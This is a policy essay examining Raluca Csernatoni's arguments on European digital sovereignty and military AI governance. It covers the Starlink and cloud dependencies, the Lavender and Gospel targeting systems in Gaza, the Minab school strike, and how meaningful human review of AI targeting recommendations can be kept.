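Another remedy is to use more suppliers, invest in domestic technology and treat digital infrastructure as a strategic resource. This would reduce dependence the most, but it is slow. ECFR notes that Starlink has 8,000 satellites, while IRIS², the EU's planned network, will have 290 and will not operate before 2031.

Csernatoni's most ambitious and least clear remedy is to democratise the entire "technology stack". The term describes digital technology as layers, each depending on the one below. *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), a plan for European digital infrastructure commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, lists seven layers: raw materials and other resources, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud services, software, and finally data and AI. Csernatoni wants to embed "public legitimacy" in algorithms, infrastructures and partnerships,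 but she does not say who would decide what.

Bria and colleagues go a little further, favouring shared data, open-source technology that works across suppliers, and independent governance that is accountable to the public. Open code would let experts inspect a system and make it easier for another company to take over running it, but it would not by itself give ordinary people a say.

In *Rethinking EU Digital Policies*, a Carnegie Europe paper published four months before *Corporate Geopolitics*, Youngs (2025) argues that technological sovereignty is necessary but not democratic in itself. European technology giants might behave no better than American ones, and EU governments with low democratic standards tend to use digital technology to strengthen their own control. The EU has done more to increase states' power over companies than citizens' power over states. Youngs wants the EU to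 spend some of its technology money on helping citizens take part in decisions.

Csernatoni's argument is ambiguous about whether governments or citizens should gain control over technology. She begins *Corporate Geopolitics* by saying that the challenge is to democratise technology, and ends by asking how "democracies can reclaim the authority to govern it". A government can reclaim authority from a company without giving its citizens any more influence. FES (2025), a policy brief from the German Friedrich Ebert Foundation, avoids the ambiguity by defining digital sovereignty as democratic control of essential technologies "by states and their people". Tech Policy Press' *If Europe Wants Digital Sovereignty It Must Reinvent Who Owns Tech* proposes democratic governance of the companies themselves.

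The requirements would differ from layer to layer. Citizens have a much stronger claim to influence over an AI system that helps decide who receives welfare benefits than over the design of a chip. A parliament could require the government to publish the contract for such a system, keep the right to cancel it, and consult the people the system affects. Decisions in war are too urgent for consultation, so elected bodies would have to set the rules beforehand.

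Starlink raises the harder problem of whose democracy counts. Ukrainians bear the consequences when SpaceX grants or refuses coverage, but SpaceX operates under American law. If Congress took over such decisions, Americans would have more democratic control over them, but Ukrainians would still have no vote. Ukraine could gain influence only through a binding agreement or a rival network, so democratisation here depends on Csernatoni's other remedies.

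### From sovereignty to leverage

By June 2026, Csernatoni had dropped the stark choice of December 2024. She wrote that autarky is "neither affordable nor desirable" and that the aim is leverage. She asked the EU's planned security strategy to identify where Europe must have its own computing for defence, which sensitive functions need European AI models, where it must guarantee access to space and communications, and where trusted partners remain the better option. The change is partly one of emphasis, since she had also called for partnerships in 2024. But advising the EU to sort its dependencies by risk is more useful than telling it to seize sovereignty, and it answers much of CEPA's complaint about cost. It also brings her close to ECFR, which wants "just enough" European capability in the most exposed areas and would let sectors such as tourism keep using American technology.

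"Leverage" is a slightly misleading name for what Csernatoni describes, which is the capacity to keep operating and making decisions when a supplier becomes unreliable. The word normally means the ability to put pressure on others. Her concept is closer to resilience, which Timmers considers necessary but not sufficient for sovereignty. Leverage in the ordinary sense would require something that other countries badly need, such as the chipmaking equipment of the Dutch company ASML. Even then, ECFR doubts that Europe would retaliate against Washington while it depends on American military protection.

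To show how dependent Europe is, Csernatoni writes that "by some estimates" the EU imports around 80 percent of its digital infrastructure, but she names no source. Her wording is closest to the summary of *EuroStack*, by Bria and colleagues, which puts the imported share of Europe's "digital technologies and infrastructures" at more than 80 percent. The European Commission's earlier *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* (2023) states, without giving a source or method, that the EU relies on foreign countries for over 80 percent of digital products, "as well as for services, infrastructures, and intellectual property". The percentage there seems to apply only to products, but the European Parliament's committee applied it to all four categories, and Csernatoni applies it to infrastructure alone. The figure is a rough estimate rather than a measurement, and its meaning has changed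 with repetition.

Trade statistics give firmer evidence of the same weakness. The EU had a $145 billion surplus in digital goods and services in 2024. But the University of Bonn's *Digital trade trap?*, a 2026 study with the Vodafone Institute, found that Ireland accounted for 87 percent of the EU's surplus in digital services between 2020 and 2024. Foreign-owned companies, many of them American, create nearly all the value in Ireland's digital sector. Excluding Ireland, the EU had a deficit of about $350 billion in digital goods and services from 2022 to 2024.

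A trade deficit is still an imperfect measure of dependence, because a country that buys from ten competing suppliers can lose one without much harm. Csernatoni would have done better to cite market shares in cloud computing. According to ECFR, three American companies hold about 70 percent of the European market, and European companies' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2025.

A draft EU law from the same month also sorts dependencies by risk. Euronews (2026) reports that its highest tier, for sectors such as defence and healthcare, would effectively bar non-European companies from public contracts. The aim is to prevent a foreign government from using a "kill switch" on hospitals or fighter jets. The ban would help only where a European company can do the job well, and that company might still need American chips, though chips already in a data centre are harder to cut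 off than a service run from abroad.

In July 2026, Csernatoni and Pawlak extended the argument to the most advanced AI models. They describe a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect disabled the models for all customers. Even a temporary loss of access could seriously harm a hospital or ministry that relies on such a model. This time the US government made the decision, which fits ECFR's account of state power over companies better than Csernatoni's earlier picture of billionaires who rival states.

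## AI in war and Europe's turn to defence technology

A European army with its own chips, satellites and AI models would still need rules for using them. In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (July 2024), Csernatoni argues that no global framework provides such rules and that the EU should lead a coalition to write them.

Csernatoni wants the debate on military AI to cover more than "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. United Nations talks had concentrated on these, but armies also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and manage supplies. Governments launched three nonbinding initiatives in 2023, all of which she finds too weak. The Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on responsible military AI that included companies and researchers. On the summit's last day, the United States launched its own political declaration,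 which she sees as a response to competition with China. In December, UN members voted for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons.

Csernatoni proposes an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and a European framework for military and dual-use AI, with risk tiers like those in the AI Act. One objection is that national security is the responsibility of member states. She answers that the effects of military AI cross borders, and that the European Defence Fund shows governments can cooperate on sensitive matters. The fund is weak evidence of this, because it gives governments money for weapons they want, whereas the framework would restrict how they use them.

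### The fog of AI war

The traditional "fog of war" is commanders' uncertainty about where the enemy is and what it intends, caused by too little information. In April 2026, Csernatoni described a "fog of AI war" caused by too much information. Scores, lists of possible targets and recommendations reach commanders faster than anyone can evaluate them, and they look more certain than they are. A commander usually knows when a scout has failed to report, but can't tell from a score of 87 out of 100 what the software overlooked.

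Csernatoni argues that AI shortens the time between detecting a target and striking it, so reviewers have less time for each recommendation. They still approve the strikes but cannot seriously contest the recommendations, and oversight becomes a formality. Meaningful human judgement requires a person with the time, information and authority to assess a recommendation and reject it. She says this person should check the identification of the target, decide whether to strike, and assess proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain). When nobody really does this, she argues, responsibility spreads among developers, data engineers, procurement officials, operators and commanders "until responsibility disappears".

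Csernatoni concludes that some targeting must stay slow, and that armies should treat the pause for human evaluation as a strategic asset. She also wants enforceable European red lines that apply from the first stages of innovation through procurement and export controls to military doctrine.

Responsibility does not disappear when a military uses AI. Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of the law of war at Utrecht University, appeared with Csernatoni on Europe Inside Out in January 2026 and said that a commander who chooses to deploy a technology must answer for its effects. Dorsey also wants accountability at the design and purchasing stages. AI does make responsibility harder to prove, because a court would have to establish what the commander could have known about a recommendation's reliability, and the software may not explain how it reached that recommendation.

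### Twenty seconds and 200 targets

Csernatoni writes that in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system scored tens of thousands of Palestinian men, and that analysts spent an average of twenty seconds reviewing each recommendation. The twenty-second figure comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call that drew on six Israeli intelligence officers. It is one officer's estimate, not an average, and the officer, "B.", was describing a check that an alleged junior militant was male. Other officers confirmed that the army required no further check of the person's identity. Permission to bomb still depended on an assessment of likely civilian deaths.

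Intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 percent correct. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. If the error rate held, around 3,700 of them did not belong to the armed groups, and confirming that they were men would not have revealed the mistake.

The investigation also complicates Csernatoni's explanation, because AI was not the only reason reviewers had so little time. The army had decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. Superiors demanded more targets, and one officer said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower of a proper check. B. had more trust in the statistics than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Lavender made this policy workable, but commanders could have kept the longer review and bombed fewer people.

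The second figure concerns Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other physical targets. Csernatoni writes that it generated 200 recommendations in under two weeks, when human officers might previously have produced fifty in a year, which would make it over 100 times faster. Her estimate matches one by Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, in WYSU's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), an NPR report. Mimran thought that twenty officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel and related systems could suggest around 200 in ten to twelve days. His figures make the systems 50 to 120 times faster than the officers. Csernatoni used his lower figure for the officers' output.

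The 200 targets probably date from the eleven-day conflict of May 2021, for which the military credited Gospel with about that many. If so, they are little guide to its output after October 2023. A high rate of suggestions also doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. NPR gives more direct evidence of a quality problem, citing a review of the 2021 trial which found that the military had kept no data on objects its analysts had rejected as targets, so Gospel had learned from one-sided examples.

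Israel's military rejects the press accounts. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. It says an analyst must examine every target independently, an intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that +972 obtained, in which the head of a military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants.

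RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully verify the claims about Lavender without access to the systems, but says the evidence suggests the Israeli military put speed before accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

In its reply, the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, but Csernatoni argues that people can follow such procedures without exercising any judgement. The IDF gives no figures for how long reviews took or how often analysts rejected a suggestion, though a high rejection rate would be good evidence against her argument.

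### Which decisions should be slow?

Csernatoni concedes that military AI saves lives. Israeli command systems assign each incoming missile to an American or Israeli battery, so that two batteries do not waste interceptors on the same missile. In Ukraine, developers retrained AI on classified battlefield data, which increased the rate at which drones engaged their targets. She also credits a new American attack drone, LUCAS, with reducing civilian harm because it recognises objects instead of flying to fixed coordinates. But she compares it only with the Iranian Shahed, which is a weak standard, and American forces had first used LUCAS less than two months before she wrote.

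Recognition software has been unreliable in difficult conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven, the main American targeting system, identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since, but a Ukrainian drone maker told the same reporter that automatic targeting still misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

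Csernatoni says that "some targeting cycles must remain slow", but she does not say which ones. Her examples suggest a test that compares the harm from a delay with the harm from a mistake. An air defence crew has seconds to stop a missile, and a mistaken launch will often waste only an interceptor. A strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years can wait while someone checks who uses it. By that test, the targeting of alleged junior militants in Gaza should also be slow, since the army was able to wait until they were at home with their families.

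Some of the slow work can happen long before an attack. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, a law article that uses Lavender as an example, divides AI-assisted targeting into stages and argues for precautions at each, including some outside the operator's control. For instance, an army must first define who counts as a lawful target. According to one of +972's sources, Lavender's training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". Lawyers could have spent weeks correcting that definition without delaying urgent strikes.

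### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States at fault. Csernatoni's April commentary discusses the Iran war but does not mention the school.

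American forces were using Maven, which Palantir supplies. Maven combines radar, satellite and drone data and proposes which unit should attack a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours.

That tempo fits Csernatoni's thesis, but the causes of the mistake were older. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the intelligence record did not reflect changes to the site. Officers believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason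 to doubt it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

How much Maven contributed is still disputed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian Schoolchildren* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's Maven system. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, but David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision.

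On this evidence, Minab happened partly because the reviewers lacked current information, an old problem in war. A longer look at the same outdated file would not have saved the children, which Csernatoni's emphasis on the pause tends to obscure. But more time would have helped if someone had used it to compare old and new satellite images. The United States chose when to start the war and the school was not going to move, so there was almost no downside to taking the time for this check.

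US Central Command has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports. This is sensible, since software can compare thousands of sites with public maps far more often than analysts can, but it will help only if enough people have time to investigate the discrepancies it finds. Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that, after grave civilian harm, no rule obliges the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

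The case also gives limited support to Csernatoni's claim about scattered responsibility. Egypt Independent quotes an official as saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. But the inquiry was still unpublished in late October, and the public cannot hold anyone responsible while it remains secret, however many people were involved.

### Who could set the limits

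Csernatoni thinks Europe may be "uniquely positioned" to lead on responsible military AI because the United States has abdicated. She cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Anthropic insisted on guardrails against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. She writes that the dispute "ended" there, but a Carnegie podcast noted that the fight over who controls military AI moved to the courts.

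Csernatoni takes the designation to mean that Washington regards ethical constraints as obstacles to innovation. That is a fair reading of the Pentagon's attitude, but it is hard to reconcile with her argument in *Corporate Geopolitics*, where she objected to a businessman deciding what an army could do. Anthropic was also a private company setting limits on a military. To be consistent, she would have to say that legislatures should write such limits into law, so that the limits do not depend on which company holds the contract.

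Later events make "abdication" look too strong. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. China's account of the talks also included a call for human control of AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement on military decisions. Csernatoni also considers human involvement an empty standard, and the officer who spent twenty seconds on each target met it.

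Even if the United States withdrew completely, the EU would not have the power to lead, because the AI Act excludes military uses and national governments command the armed forces. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* questions whether international agreements have any effect in practice when the most powerful countries openly sideline them.

The EU has more influence as a funder. The 2021 European Defence Fund regulation already bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. The EU could add conditions for targeting software, such as recording how long people take to review its recommendations and how often they reject them. Governments could put similar terms in their own contracts. Dorsey recommends that they require suppliers to demonstrate compliance with the law before a purchase.

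An army would have to test its AI software at purchase and again after important updates. Schwarz (2024) argues in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* that current AI systems are by nature constantly revised, which makes them hard to govern. On the podcast with Dorsey, Csernatoni said that Ukrainians can reconfigure some of their systems weekly or even daily. EU funding conditions would still not cover systems that a government bought with its own money.

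### Defence technology without a stated purpose

A government can review each strike carefully and still not know whether the strikes will achieve anything. Steven Feldstein, a colleague of Csernatoni's at Carnegie in Washington, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory in Iran. The European Leadership Network's *AI enables strategic stupidity. That should terrify Europe* (2026) similarly argues that new technology gives the United States tactical excellence and makes foolish strategy easier to pursue.

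The European Commission promotes what it calls "new defence", which relies on cheap weapons, rapid updates, start-ups and lessons from Ukraine. In June 2026, Csernatoni argued that the EU's projects on drones, the eastern border, missiles and satellites are necessary but do not add up to a theory of European defence. "A shield is a posture, not a strategy", she wrote, because it addresses how Europe might absorb an attack more than how it would keep the initiative. She wanted the EU's planned security strategy to set out which conflicts Europe is preparing for, what military effects it wants and which political limits it will keep.

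She also asks for "strategic conversion", the capacity to turn civilian breakthroughs into military equipment and bring military advances back into the wider economy. This is a considerable change from 2024, when she called the military use of systems designed for civilian tasks "mission creep" and found it more troubling than a distant AI catastrophe. She still wants limits, and warns against turning every start-up, laboratory and data space into a defence asset. But she gives no test for telling acceptable conversion from mission creep. Training a targeting model on Europeans' phone records would raise much more serious problems than selling the same navigation software to farmers and armies. A workable test would probably have to consider where the data came from and how directly the software contributes to a decision to attack.

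Finally, she warns Europe not to "sleepwalk" into a military capable of machine-speed war before deciding which forms of human judgement it wants to defend. National governments would make most of those decisions, partly through NATO. The warning conflicts somewhat with her remark that military capability increasingly depends on how quickly a force can decide and strike. A force could act quickly in air defence and slowly in planned attacks, but she does not draw that distinction here either.

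Csernatoni reports that some sceptics ask whether the EU needs another strategy or should simply implement the ones it has. She says their doubts point to a real danger of building new weapons without deciding what kind of power Europe wants to be, but this does not answer their question. The EU already has the Strategic Compass, a 2022 plan with a shared assessment of threats and a long list of commitments. Governments that need air defences and drones now have good reason to buy them without waiting for a new strategy. The sceptics' case is weaker for targeting software. Once an army has trained its staff and organised its headquarters around a fast system, adding time for human review will be difficult, so governments should settle the rules for that review before they buy.
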